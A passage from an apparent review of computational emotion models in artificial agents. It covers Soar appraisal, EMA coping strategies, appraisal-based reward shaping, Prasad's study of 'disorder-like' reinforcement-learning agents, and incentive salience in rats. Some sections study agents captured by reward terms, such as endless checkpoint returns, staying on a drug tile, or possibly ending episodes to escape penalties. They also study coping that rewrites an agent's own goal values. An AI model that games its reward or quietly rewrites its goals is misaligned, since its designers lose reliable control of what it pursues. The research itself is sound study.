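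Emotion in this model can change on every pass, so the agent also has a mood that carries over. On each pass, the mood moves 10% of the way towards the current emotion and then fades by 1%. Mood and emotion combine, one dimension at a time, into what Marinier and colleagues call the feeling, which influences the agent's decision to give up. Under their formula, a good mood reduces the effect of a setback much more than an equally strong bad mood increases it. For example, a setback with a conduciveness of −0.5 produces a feeling of −0.26 if the agent's mood on that dimension is +0.3, and −0.51 if it is −0.3.

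The agent can give up only while it is working on a subtask, such as finding a way round a wall, and only if its feeling of conduciveness is negative. It then makes a weighted random choice between giving up and attending to one of the available stimuli, and the weight of giving up rises exponentially with the intensity of the feeling.

Marinier and colleagues ran the agent 1,000 times in each of five mazes. In four of them the goal was 44 moves away, and in the fifth no route led to it. Lining an open path with walls slowed the agent down, because walls drew its attention, but it still always reached the goal. That path needed no subtasks, so the agent could not give up. In the two solvable mazes that did need subtasks, it sometimes gave up. In the impossible maze it always gave up, and slightly sooner than in its failed runs of the hardest solvable one. It detected that its subtasks were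 not bringing it closer to the goal, which made its feelings worse.

Recognising an impossible task is useful, since many programs would keep trying until they ran out of resources. In the solvable mazes, however, the agent failed because it gave up too early. Marinier and colleagues think its negative feelings justified giving up, but in those runs positive and negative feelings were nearly equal. The random draw is a simpler explanation, because an agent with a 2% chance of giving up at each of 35 choices will fail about half the time, even if it is making steady progress.

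### Plans, beliefs and coping in EMA

EMA, short for "emotion and adaptation", starts from Lazarus's cycle. The agent keeps a record called the causal interpretation, which contains past events, the present state of the world and future plans, along with the probability and utility of each outcome and the actions the agent intends (Marsella and Gratch, 2009, *EMA*). Perception and planning update this record, sometimes slowly. Appraisal then runs over all of it, quickly and automatically, and rates each relevant state for desirability, likelihood, expectedness, cause, controllability and changeability. Controllability covers what the agent could do about the state, and changeability covers what might change without its help. An undesirable outcome produces fear if it is uncertain and sadness if it is certain, while a desirable one produces hope or joy.

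This design differs from Scherer's theory, in which the checks run in a fixed order so that a person wastes no effort on irrelevant events. Marsella and Gratch think that all the checks run at once and seem to follow an order only because the information for some arrives later. They illustrate this with a video from their laboratory in which a pigeon flies in through a window. Within 2.6 seconds, an actor appears surprised and then frightened, raises an umbrella to hit the bird, and finally moves to help it. EMA reproduces most of this sequence. Its simulated actor first rates the threat as uncontrollable because the bird is too close to hit, then backs away far enough to hit it and rates the threat as more controllable. At the end, EMA predicted anger, but the real actor seemed to show concern for the bird. The example is also weak evidence against Scherer, because the modellers chose how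 long each action took, and Marsella and Gratch concede that models with several interacting processes are hard to falsify.

In EMA, many appraisals are active at once. The agent adjusts their strength for mood, then copes with the strongest of those that its latest mental operation touched. Mood in EMA sums up everything in the current record, whereas in the Soar model it is a trace of past emotions. EMA's coping strategies differ in what they change.

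| What changes | Strategy | When EMA prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| The world or the plan | Act, make a plan, or ask someone for help | Controllability is medium or high |
| The timing | Wait | Controllability is moderate or low, changeability high |
| Attention | Seek more information | Controllability is high |
| Attention | Stop monitoring the problem | Controllability is low |
| Beliefs | Wishful thinking, shifting blame | Controllability is low |
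| Intentions | Resignation: drop the intention, keep the desire | Controllability is low |
| Values | Distancing: care less about a threatened goal | Controllability is low |
| Values | Positive reinterpretation: care more about a good side effect | Controllability is low |

An example from Gratch and Marsella (2004) illustrates the difference between an intention and a value. Dr. Tom, a simulated cancer specialist, is treating an eleven-year-old boy in severe pain. Only morphine will help, but the doctor believes it may hasten the boy's death, which has a utility of −100. Having agreed to relieve the pain, the doctor intends to give morphine but hopes that the boy's mother will refuse permission. When she consents, the doctor can cope by denial, which lowers his estimate of the chance that morphine will hasten death. His fear and anger then weaken, although the drug is no safer than before.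 Positive reinterpretation can go further by leading a doctor who had decided against morphine to value pain relief more highly and then decide to give it.

### A locked ward

Suppose the hospital robot reaches the ward and finds the door locked, though it was 90% sure the door would be open. In the Soar model, Encode rates the door as sudden (0.8), unpredictable (0.6), mildly unpleasant (−0.4) and fully relevant to the goal (1), so Attend will probably pick it over the empty corridor. Comprehend then adds values for conduciveness (−1), control (−0.8), power (−0.8) and discrepancy (1). Surprise is therefore 0.9, the other appraisals average 0.56, and the intensity is 0.5.

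So far the model has only redirected the robot's attention. The robot can't act on a locked door, so it dismisses the door, and then dismisses the corridor because it leads away from the ward. With nothing left to examine, Tasking sets a subtask, such as reaching the other side of the wall by any route. The delivery remains the goal, but the robot can now give up, which is the only step that changes the goal and does so by deleting it. If giving up and each of three directions the robot could examine have a weight of 2, the chance that it gives up is one in four. Once it has dismissed two of the directions, the chance is one in two.

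Suppose the robot assigns a utility of 80 to the patient having the medicine and initially estimates a 95% chance of success. In EMA, its fear is the utility times the chance of failure, which is 80 × 0.05 = 4. The locked door cuts the chance of success to 10%, so fear rises to 80 × 0.90 = 72. This redirects the robot's attention, and coping determines what happens next. The table shows some possible results, assuming the robot has repeated wishful thinking or distancing several times.

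| Response | Believed chance of success | Utility | Still intends to deliver? | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 80 | Yes | 72 |
| Ask a nurse to open the door | 70% | 80 | Yes | 24 |
| Wishful thinking | 50% | 80 | Yes | 40 |
| Resignation | 10% | 80 | No | 72, but less often in focus |
| Distancing | 10% | 40 | Yes, for now | 36 |

Fear falls in three of these cases, but only asking the nurse brings the medicine closer to the patient. Wishful thinking resembles self-delusion, except that the robot alters a belief rather than its sensors. EMA prioritizes action when controllability is high, but it calculates controllability only from actions already in the causal interpretation. A robot that has not yet considered asking the nurse will therefore rate the problem as uncontrollable and may resign itself too early.

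The responses also lead to different behavior if someone unlocks the door ten minutes later. A resigned robot still has the goal of getting the medicine to the patient, so it can form the intention again. A robot that has distanced itself gives that goal half the weight and may choose another job. The Soar robot that gave up no longer has a delivery goal to resume.

### Coping that rewrites the goal

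In *The Architectural Role of Emotion in Cognitive Systems* (2006), Gratch and Marsella describe emotion as a way of recognising threats and opportunities and directing an agent's resources towards them. The appraisal step alone serves the goals an agent already has, since both models rate events against those goals. The full cycle in EMA doesn't always do so, because coping can change the utilities that the next appraisal will use. After enough distancing, for example, appraisal will rate a locked door as a minor problem, which is correct given the new utilities.

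Some of these changes do serve the agent's wider goals. A robot that drops an impossible delivery can move on to another. Gratch and Marsella suggest in the 2006 chapter that coping could help an agent decide which of two conflicting commitments to abandon, by weighing one against the other. Resignation also meets Cohen and Levesque's criterion for dropping a goal, if the goal really is unattainable.

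Distancing is harder to defend on these grounds. Lowering only the value of a means, such as getting through this particular door, would count as reprioritisation, but EMA already lowers that value when the plan stops working, because it derives the value of a means from the ends it serves. Distancing therefore seems to add something only when it lowers the value of an end, and EMA has no higher goal against which to check that change. An agent of the kind Omohundro describes would judge the change by its current utilities and refuse it, whereas EMA selects it because controllability is low, without making that judgement.

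Gratch and Marsella acknowledge this difficulty in their 2004 paper, noting that decision theory normally treats utilities as fixed and that an agent should not be free to wish away important goals. EMA therefore changes beliefs and utilities in small steps and reverses the changes if observations contradict them. This protects beliefs fairly well, since a robot that has come to believe the door will open can check, but it protects utilities much less, because no observation could show that the delivery should be worth 80 and not 40. Even beliefs lose this protection if the robot also copes by no longer monitoring the door. Gratch and Marsella mention a parallel in people who avoid company that might challenge a comforting belief.

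These coping strategies are an advantage for EMA's original purpose. Its designers wanted virtual people for training exercises, including an army sergeant who may blame the other driver after a road accident. They also note that such distortions may reduce people's stress and help them live longer. Marsella and Gratch report that EMA's predictions agreed well with people's responses in artificial situations. That supports EMA as a model of human coping, but the same strategies will sometimes lead such a model to abandon a goal.

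MicroPsi, which Joscha Bach developed from Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory, gives an agent built-in needs such as energy, affiliation and competence. The agent's goals are situations it has learned will satisfy a need. An agent that can't reach one charger may drop that goal, but its need for energy remains, so it looks for another. Emotion in MicroPsi comes largely from general settings, including arousal, the level of detail in perception, and how strong a competing motive must be to replace the current one. In LIDA, an architecture by Stan Franklin and colleagues, feelings make some contents more likely to win a competition for attention. LIDA broadcasts the winning content to the rest of the system, where it guides learning and the choice of action. Feelings therefore mainly affect what the agent notices, though over time they can also change what it learns to pursue.

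A designer could apply MicroPsi's separation to an agent like EMA by letting coping drop intentions but not change the utilities the designer set. The robot would then stop waiting at the locked door but still have a reason to come back when it opened.

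## Appraisals used as reward signals

In the Soar model and in EMA, an appraisal affects how the agent responds to its current situation. A designer can also add the appraisal to the reward, so that the agent learns to seek situations it appraises well and avoid those it appraises badly. The appraisal then has a more lasting influence because it changes the agent's policy. A fright holds an agent's attention only briefly, but a penalty for fright can produce a change in policy that may last long after the danger has gone.

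Moerland and colleagues found that designers who use emotion to change the reward do so by addition. For appraisals, the usual form is

r′ = r + φ₁ζ₁ + φ₂ζ₂ + … + φₙζₙ

where r is the task reward, each ζ is an appraisal that the agent computes from its own experience, and each φ is the weight of that appraisal. Relevance, for example, can be 1/(1 + d), where d is the estimated distance to the goal. Recency can be 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last visited a place, so a place it left ten steps ago scores 0.9.

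Even a sensible appraisal can do harm if its weight is too large. Suppose the hospital robot is in the corridor, one step from the ward. Delivery gives 10 points and ends the run, and γ is 0.9. After every step, the robot also receives φ times the relevance of its location, which is 1 in the ward and 0.5 in the corridor. If φ is 1, delivering now is worth 11 and waiting in the corridor forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, so the robot delivers. If φ is 3, delivering is worth 13 and waiting is worth 15, so the robot waits forever because it gets more reward for staying near its goal than for reaching it.

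Some designers avoid this problem by rewarding changes, mainly in homeostatic agents, which are designed to keep internal quantities such as energy near a set point. A robot that charges its battery from 40% to 70% might earn 30 points, then earn nothing once the battery is full. It also loses points as the battery runs down, so it gains nothing by draining the battery and refilling it. Designers usually base appraisal rewards on the level, not the change, probably because they assume that appraisals do not satiate, as Moerland and colleagues suggest.

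### Other places where a signal can enter

An emotional signal can also affect a learning agent without changing its reward. Moerland and colleagues distinguish four other arrangements.

| Where the signal enters | Example |
|---|---|
| The state | The social robot Maggie treats fear as part of its situation and learns separate action values for it |
| Learning parameters | Surprise lowers an agent's learning rate, and fear lowers its discount factor |
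| Action choice | High frustration makes an agent switch to another behaviour |
| Nowhere | A robot displays emotion by gesture, voice or face, with no effect on what it learns |

Most of these uses of appraisal leave the best policy unchanged. An agent with fear in its state may act differently when it is afraid, but the same reward still determines which actions are worth taking. The learning rate and the amount of exploration affect what an agent discovers and how soon. A bad setting can therefore leave it with a poor policy, but it doesn't change how success is measured.

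The discount factor, γ, is an exception. Suppose a robot can earn 5 points two steps away or 10 points eight steps away. With γ at 0.95, these rewards are worth about 4.5 and 6.6 points, so the robot should go to the farther one. If fear lowers γ to 0.8, they are worth about 3.2 and 1.7 points, and the nearer one becomes the better choice although neither reward has changed.

In most of these systems, the designer chooses which emotion affects which parameter. Williams and colleagues' 2015 robot, which Moerland and colleagues single out for praise, learned these links in training. It developed one internal signal that rose with progress and control and made it drive faster, and another that rose with pain and novelty and made it drive slower. Williams and colleagues named the signals "happy" and "fear" only afterwards.

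### Early evidence of benefit

In 2008, Robert Marinier and John Laird turned the Soar appraisal model into a learning agent and tested it in a maze. Moerland and colleagues list the agent's reward as the sum of its appraisals. Pleasantness and control rose when there were no obstacles, and relevance rose when the estimated distance to the goal was short. The agent learned faster than one without emotion. In Marinier's doctoral thesis, *A Computational Unification of Cognitive Control, Emotion, and Learning*, the combined model also led to a way to set the agent's learning and exploration rates automatically.

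However, the comparison was not quite fair. Moerland and colleagues point out that the emotional agent had an estimate of its distance to the goal, which the baseline agent lacked. The estimate did not always rise with the true distance, but even a rough estimate helps a lot in a maze. A better test would have given the baseline agent the same estimate.

The same objection applies to *Emotion-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Sequeira, Melo and Paiva, 2011), which turned four appraisals into rewards. Novelty was high in places the agent had seldom visited, control in places it had often visited, and relevance near the goal. Valence compared the current reward with the agent's estimate of value. The relative weights of novelty and control therefore determined whether the agent preferred new places or familiar ones. The researchers searched for the weights that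 made the agent most successful at its task.

In the journal version, *Learning by Appraising* (2014), the tuned agents outperformed ordinary ones in several foraging worlds. The advantage was clearest where the agents' limited perception caused them difficulty. This makes sense because an agent that cannot see where its prey has gone learns little from a reward for catching it, and a small reward for visiting unfamiliar places encourages it to look. But if the search included a weight of zero for every appraisal, which would reproduce the ordinary agent, it was unlikely to produce a worse one in the worlds used for tuning, so new worlds are a harder test.

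*Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2016) summarises a later study in which the same researchers ran such a test. They also used genetic programming to find the appraisals instead of choosing them by hand. Genetic programming improves a population of formulas through selection, random mutation and crossover, which exchanges parts between formulas. Each formula was a reward function built from quantities such as the number of visits to a state, the value of an action or the perceived distance to a goal. An agent learned with each reward function in small foraging worlds, and its fitness was the number of prey it caught. The researchers kept the fittest agents, altered the reward functions of the others, and repeated the process until it converged.

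Five signals emerged from the best reward functions:

- the task reward that the agent expects from an action;
- the action's estimated long-term value;
- its advantage, meaning how it compares with the best action available;
- its predictability, meaning how likely it is to lead to a particular state;
- the novelty of the state, which entered as a negative measure.

Sequeira and colleagues then tested weighted sums of these signals in larger, more complex worlds based on the game Pac-Man. The signals again guided the agents better than the task reward alone, but their weights had to be retuned with a simple search.

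Sequeira and colleagues also found correspondences between the signals and the main dimensions of appraisal theory, although the theory had not guided the search. The match is suggestive but loose. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already compute expected reward, long-term value and advantage, and the search could only combine the inputs it started with. The study supports the claim that an agent with poor perception benefits from rewards based on its own history more strongly than the claim that those rewards have to be appraisals.

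### Turning up one term at a time

All these researchers had an outside measure of success and favoured reward functions that improved it. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (July 2026), Prasad took roughly the opposite approach, strengthening one reward term at a time to see how the agent's behaviour would go wrong.

Prasad's agent moves through small grid worlds. It sees a patch of seven by seven squares and can turn left, turn right or step forward. It learns by proximal policy optimisation, a common method that improves a policy in small steps. Six appraisals (relevance, goal congruence, certainty, novelty, coping potential and anticipation) feed into the network that estimates value. The reward is

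r′ = r − Σᵢ [lᵢ(1 − ζᵢ) + hᵢζᵢ] − effort + check + drug − shock

Here ζᵢ is an appraisal between 0 and 1, lᵢ is the penalty for a low value, and hᵢ is the penalty for a high value. The other terms are a penalty for stepping forward, a bonus for returning to a checkpoint, a bonus for being on a "drug" tile, and a penalty for being on a "trauma" tile. Prasad switched on one term at a time and named the results after psychiatric disorders: anxiety, mania, depression, obsessive-compulsive checking, addiction and post-traumatic stress. Lowering the discount factor produced a seventh, impulsivity.

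Only anxiety and mania work through an appraisal, namely coping potential:

coping potential = 1 − k/(n + ε)

where k is the number of threats in view, n is the total number of threats, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the agent sees one of four lava squares, its coping potential is 0.75. With an anxiety weight of 0.3, that step costs it 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 points. Mania reverses the penalty, so the agent does better with lava in sight.

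In Scherer's theory, coping potential depends on whether a person could control an event or live with it. But Prasad's formula counts only visible threats, so an agent could raise its coping potential by turning away from the lava, much as EMA's simulated people can cope with a problem by no longer monitoring it.

Prasad ran 1,375 configurations. Most conditions had 10 agents, each trained separately with its own random seed, and anxiety had 30. Prasad chose the main measure for each disorder before the experiments and tested every trained agent over 40 episodes. The table shows the average results for three disorders, with an ordinary agent for comparison.

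| Disorder and measure | Doses | Ordinary agent | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety: choice of the risky goal | 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 | 73% | 43% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Checking rate | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 26% | 29% |
| Addiction: time on the drug tile | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 76% |

Besides the ordinary agent, Prasad used three controls. One had random numbers in place of the appraisals, one had a novelty bonus, and one received the appraisals as input without any reward for them. None developed the disorders, though the agents with the novelty bonus entered the lava while exploring and solved only 6% of the episodes in one world. The closest comparison for anxiety is the agents with unrewarded appraisals, which chose the risky goal 53% of the time. The difference between that and the 43% at the lowest dose is within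 the margin of error.

In the anxiety test, two goals are equally far away. The better one lies behind a corridor lined with lava, and the safe one is worth only 15% as much. Agents at the highest dose always took the safe goal. They still completed the task, so a designer who watched only the success rate would not have noticed that they were giving up most of the available reward.

For anxiety, the dose mainly changed how many agents were affected, although Prasad describes the effect of every term as graded. The confidence intervals are as wide as they can be for the reported averages, which implies that almost every agent stuck to one goal across all episodes. At the lowest dose, about 13 of the 30 agents always took the risky goal and the other 17 never did.

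At the highest dose, avoidance may have been the best policy for the altered reward. If the better goal is worth 1 point, three steps with all the lava in view subtract 0.9, more than the 0.85 the agent would gain by going there. At a dose of 0.03, it would take 29 such steps to cancel the gain, far more than a nine-by-nine grid should require. Yet only about a fifth of the agents took the risky goal at that dose. The penalty probably affected how they learned, by making their first attempts at the corridor less rewarding until they settled on the safe goal and stopped trying.

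Learning the task first gave agents little protection. Prasad also switched on each term in agents trained without it. With a quarter of the usual training, all seven disorders appeared, and anxiety, checking, impulsivity and post-traumatic stress came close to full strength.

### Penalties that no longer track the threat

Prasad tested whether any penalty of the same size would have disrupted the agent as much by keeping the anxiety weight at its highest value and changing the appraisal that went into the penalty. One version shuffled the appraisals among agents running in parallel, so the penalties were the same overall but fell in the wrong situations. Another used random numbers, and a third used a different appraisal.

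With the correct appraisal, none of the 10 agents took the risky route, and they stayed an average of 6.64 squares from the lava. With scrambled appraisals, agents avoided the risky route at most 20% of the time and stayed 3.0 to 3.5 squares away. The shuffled version is the cleanest comparison because it keeps the exact distribution of penalties, which random numbers or another appraisal may not.

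The agent learned to avoid lava only when the penalty depended on where the lava was, so the size of the penalty alone can't explain the avoidance. The result is weaker evidence that appraisal matters in any psychological sense, because coping potential in this agent only measures how much lava is in view. A designer who had never heard of appraisal theory could have written the same function as a penalty for looking at lava.

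Scrambling had a weaker effect for mania. In another world, where the corridor was too narrow for the distance from the lava to vary, scrambling made no difference for either disorder.

### The checking bonus that captured the agent

Prasad needed three attempts to get agents to check. Prasad expected doubt to lead to checking, so the first attempt penalised low certainty, but agents checked less than before. The certainty appraisal measures how strongly the agent prefers one action to the others, so the penalty rewarded decisiveness, and a decisive agent does not go back to check.

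In the second attempt, the agent received a fixed bonus each time it returned to a checkpoint. Below a certain size, the agent ignored the bonus and did its task normally. Above that size, it kept returning to the checkpoint endlessly and its task success fell to zero. Prasad found no intermediate setting that produced moderate checking.

A simple calculation helps explain the lack of a middle ground. Suppose the agent can return to the checkpoint every ten steps with no time limit. With Prasad's discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of b points per return is worth roughly 10b in total. If the goal is worth 1 point, the bonus is worth pursuing forever when b is well above 0.1 and not at all when b is well below it. Each return earns the same bonus, so an agent that has a reason to return once has the same reason to return again.

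The third attempt added habituation. Each return within an episode earned half as much reward as the one before, so the total could never exceed twice the first reward. At a dose of 0.4, the rewards were 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on, totaling at most 0.8. Checking then rose gradually with the dose, and agents kept completing the task until the highest dose.

Habituation therefore ended the capture by limiting what the agent could gain from the checkpoint. However, an agent that checks a few times still reaches its goal late, like the hospital robot that watches the screen for two steps. At the highest dose, the total of 1.2 points could exceed the value of the goal, which may be why performance suffered there.

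The addiction term did not habituate, following David Redish's model of addiction. At a dose of 0.05, twenty steps on the drug tile give as much reward as a 1-point goal, ignoring discounting. Around that dose, agents began to abandon the goal altogether.

### Removing the term

Prasad then trained the most severely affected agents further, five with the harmful term still in place and five without it.

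| Disorder | Measure | Term kept | Term removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mania | Death rate | 53% | 0% |
| Checking | Checking rate | 23% | 0% |
| Addiction | Time on the drug tile | 68% | 0% |
| Anxiety | Choice of the risky goal | 0% | 20% |
| Post-traumatic stress | Use of the short route | 0% | 20% |
| Depression | Share of actions that move forward | 0% | 20% |
| Impulsivity | Choice of the far reward | 11% | 0% |

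Mania, checking and addiction disappeared. An addicted agent that keeps visiting the drug tile finds that it is no longer rewarding, so it learns to go elsewhere. But an anxious agent keeps taking the safe route, which still leads to a reward, and never enters the corridor where it would find that the penalty has gone. For both anxiety and post-traumatic stress, the average of 20% almost certainly means that one agent in five recovered completely and the other four did not recover at all.

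The same could easily happen to a hospital robot. Suppose its designer penalises it for entering a crowded corridor while builders are working there, so it learns a long detour. When the builders leave, the designer removes the penalty. The detour still gets the medicine to the ward, so the robot may keep using it for months, even though its reward no longer favours the detour over the short route.

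Prasad first tried to cure avoidance by rewarding agents for reaching the feared route, but this failed because they never went there and so never received the reward. Penalizing the safe route worked much better. Prasad gradually reduced this penalty to zero during training, then tested the agents in the original world. In this test, 93% of the anxious agents now chose the risky goal, and 90% of those with post-traumatic stress used the short route. Prasad compares the method to exposure therapy, in which a patient confronts a feared situation without the usual means of escape.

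The 93% is higher than the 73% for ordinary agents, which never had the anxiety term. The penalty on the safe route may therefore have done more than undo the damage, by teaching agents about a route that some ordinary agents never properly learned. That was desirable here because the risky goal was better. The same training could be harmful if the feared route were still dangerous, so a designer needs to know which fears are out of date before using it.

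### Were the effects written into the reward?

Prasad accepts that it is hardly a discovery when an agent rewarded for standing on a tile stands there, and treats the dose-response results only as a check that each reward term works as intended. Prasad considers three findings that no reward term specified more important: the pattern of recovery, the arrangement of the disorders in a two-dimensional space, and the effects of combining two terms.

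The pattern of recovery is the most convincing of the three. It depends on what the agent experiences after the term is gone, which none of the terms specifies. An agent that learns only from the places it visits would also be expected to recover this way, so the pattern probably extends beyond these particular disorders.

The two-dimensional space is weaker evidence. Prasad places each disorder by how much its agents pursue reward and how much they avoid threats, and describes mania as the mirror image of anxiety. Some opposition was likely from the start, since the two terms penalise opposite values of the same appraisal. Prasad's coordinates also don't show much of a mirror image. Anxiety is at 0 for reward and +1 for avoidance, so its opposite would be at 0 and −1, but mania is at +1 and −0.2. In a separate analysis without hand-picked axes, the disorders formed distinguishable groups,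 with a separation score of 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1. The score fell towards zero when Prasad included the lower doses.

Mania alone led to death rates of 70% and 82% at two doses, but adding impulsivity unexpectedly reduced them to zero. Prasad's explanation is that reaching the lava takes several committed steps, which a short-sighted agent will not take. However, it is uncertain whether mania made the agents reckless. The manic agent is penalized whenever little lava is in view, and death ends the penalties, so some of these agents may have learned to end the episode early to avoid them.

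The study has other limitations. Prasad chose the checking doses by trying out values and keeping the range in which checking rose while the agent still did its task, so the smooth curve partly reflects that choice. Prasad also planned to analyse only agents that succeeded in at least half their episodes, but the reported results include agents with the highest effort cost, which never moved forward and so cannot have reached a goal. In the world with moving obstacles, even the ordinary agent succeeded only 30% of the time, so it is a poor baseline for healthy behaviour there.

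The worlds are also very small. Prasad repeated three of the experiments in a simple three-dimensional world, with an agent that saw raw images and had no appraisal inputs. The addiction bonus again drew the agent to the drug object, where it spent about three-quarters of its time at the higher doses, and the effort penalty again stopped it from moving. Anxiety had no measurable effect because the ordinary agent already took the safe route every time. The main text gives five agents per condition for this experiment, but the appendix gives three.

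A 2017 survey by Moerland and colleagues found the same weakness across the field. Most researchers built their own small worlds, and the survey found no case of one group reusing another's emotional test. Prasad's study does better because three of its seven worlds are standard tasks that others can run. But its main tests of anxiety and addiction used purpose-built worlds with one safe alternative or one drug tile. A robot in a real hospital would have many more ways to avoid its task and to return to it.

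## Incentive salience and the pull of cues

The agents in Prasad's addiction experiment stayed on the drug tile because it gave them reward. Animals also approach objects that give them no reward. If a metal lever slides into a rat's cage just before sugar water squirts into its mouth, the rat soon learns to approach and nibble the lever, although it would get the sugar anyway. Incentive salience is this motivational pull, which a cue gains from its association with reward and from the animal's current internal state.

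### Wanting and liking

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson used incentive salience to explain what dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, contributes to reward. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998), they reviewed the evidence, tested animals with depleted dopamine, and concluded that dopamine makes rewards and their cues attractive but causes neither the pleasure of a reward nor learning about it. They call the attraction "wanting" and the pleasure "liking".

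Experimenters can measure liking and wanting separately. A rat that likes a taste licks its lips and paws, and one that dislikes it gapes. Experimenters measure wanting by how readily the rat approaches or works for something. Liking and wanting usually go together, but people with an addiction may intensely want a drug that they no longer enjoy and don't expect to enjoy.

*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* credits two earlier psychologists with the ideas behind the theory of how cues become attractive. Dalbir Bindra proposed that a cue takes on some of the motivational features of the reward it predicts. Frederick Toates added that the cue's pull depends on the animal's current state, so a cue for food attracts a hungry animal much more than a full one.

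Suppose someone hurrying to a train passes a bakery. The bakery's sign has perceptual salience if it is large or flashing, whatever the shop sells. The sign's learned value reflects how good the bread was on earlier visits. Its incentive salience is how strongly it draws the person in now, which is greater before lunch than after. In an appraisal, the person relates the bakery to their goals. They may judge that stopping would mean missing the train and still go in.

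Some researchers equate incentive salience with learned value. In *A computational substrate for incentive salience* (2003), McClure, Daw and Montague treated a cue's pull as its value V, which an animal learns through the temporal-difference error. If they are right, a cue's pull can change only after the animal has new experience of the reward.

### The kappa model

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, keep the learned value but add a factor κ (kappa) for the state of the body and brain when the animal meets the cue:

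Ṽ(sₜ) = r̃(rₜ, κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁)

Here Ṽ is the incentive salience of the cue, rₜ is the reward the animal has learned to associate with it, and γV(sₜ₊₁) is the discounted value of what comes next. The function r̃ adjusts the reward for the animal's state in one of two ways:

r̃ = κ × rₜ  or  r̃ = rₜ + log κ

When κ is 1, both formulas return the learned value. An appetite raises κ above 1, and satiety lowers it below 1.

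The multiplying form suits rewards that vary between neutral and attractive. If a sugar cue has a learned value of 1.3, its pull is 6.5 when κ is 5 and 0.26 when κ is 0.2. But multiplication can't make an unpleasant thing attractive. When κ is 5, a cue for very salty water with a learned value of −1.3 would fall to −6.5. The adding form gives −1.3 + 1.6 = 0.3, so the animal approaches the cue.

Reversing the sign would also make the salt cue attractive, but it would put rewards in the wrong order. If three salt solutions have values of −0.5, −1 and −1.5, reversing the signs gives the nastiest one the highest value. Adding 1.6 gives 1.1, 0.6 and 0.1, so the mildest solution still has the highest value.

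In either form, κ changes the cue's pull at once but not its learned value, so the old pull returns when κ returns to its earlier value. Zhang and colleagues note that multiplying rewards by a positive number or adding a constant preserves the best policy. However, this applies only if all rewards change in the same way, and in their model each appetite has its own κ. If food and water are each worth 1 and hunger triples the value of food, the best policy changes, and the animal should now go to the food.

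The model also implies that a change of state affects some cues more than others. Zhang and colleagues describe rats that learned a sequence of one cue, then another, then sugar. If the sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the cues are worth 0.9 and 1 in the normal state. If κ rises to 3, the later cue is worth 3 and the earlier one stays at 0.9. Amphetamine similarly had a selective effect on neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that carries reward signals, amplifying their response to the later cue. The rats still received sugar in these tests, though, so they could have relearned its value.

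### The salt-appetite experiment

A cleaner test removes that chance. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Berridge and Mike Robinson trained 12 rats with three levers. One lever came before water about three times saltier than seawater was squirted into the rat's mouth. Another came before sugar water, and the third before nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

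The experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and all of them stayed within 8 centimetres of it. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. The rats did not taste the salt again until later that day, when they mostly licked their lips instead of gaping. A few days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever became partly repulsive again.

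If the rats had stored only a value for the lever, it would still have been negative, because nothing had happened since training to change it. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats must also have learned that the lever predicted a salty taste, and combined that knowledge with their new need. They concede that the κ model describes the size of the change but not how the brain calculates it. The calculation may be fairly simple, since rats without a neocortex can also revalue salt cues.

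The experiment shows that an animal's priorities can change immediately, without relearning, and largely change back when its state returns to normal. Learned values are therefore a poor guide to behaviour in an untested state. Someone who had studied these rats only when they had enough sodium would have predicted, with good evidence, that they would always avoid the lever.

The effect may be limited to certain kinds of behaviour. Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier experiments, sodium-deprived rats failed to perform a learned action that would get them salt until they had tasted it while deprived. The role of dopamine is also in doubt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to Berridge's account, had no effect on salt appetite. This is a problem for the proposed brain mechanism, but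 less of one for the κ formula, which doesn't depend on a particular brain chemical.

### A reward that learning cannot cancel

In the κ model, the learned values stay accurate while the pull of a cue changes. The neuroscientist David Redish described a case where the learned value itself goes wrong. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), starts from the hypothesis that bursts of dopamine carry the temporal-difference error, which normally fades as an animal learns to predict a reward. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, however well the animal predicts it. For a delay of one step, Redish's error is

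δ = max(γ[R + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D)

where R is the drug's ordinary reward and D is the dopamine surge. The error can never fall below D, so learning never stops.

Suppose an ordinary reward and a drug are each worth 10 points and end the trial. The drug also has a surge of 1. For simplicity, γ is 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and both values start at 0.

| Trial | Ordinary reward: error | Ordinary reward: value afterwards | Drug: error | Drug: value afterwards |
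|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 8.25 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 8.75 | 2.75 | 9.63 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 9.38 | 1.38 | 10.31 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 9.69 | 1 | 10.81 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 9.84 | 1 | 11.31 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 9.99 | 1 | 13.31 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 58.31 |

The two values are similar for the first few trials. From trial 5 on, the floor keeps the drug's error at 1, so the drug's value rises by 0.5 each trial, while the value of the ordinary reward settles at 10. Without the floor, the surge would only add 1 to the error each trial, and the drug's value would settle at 11.

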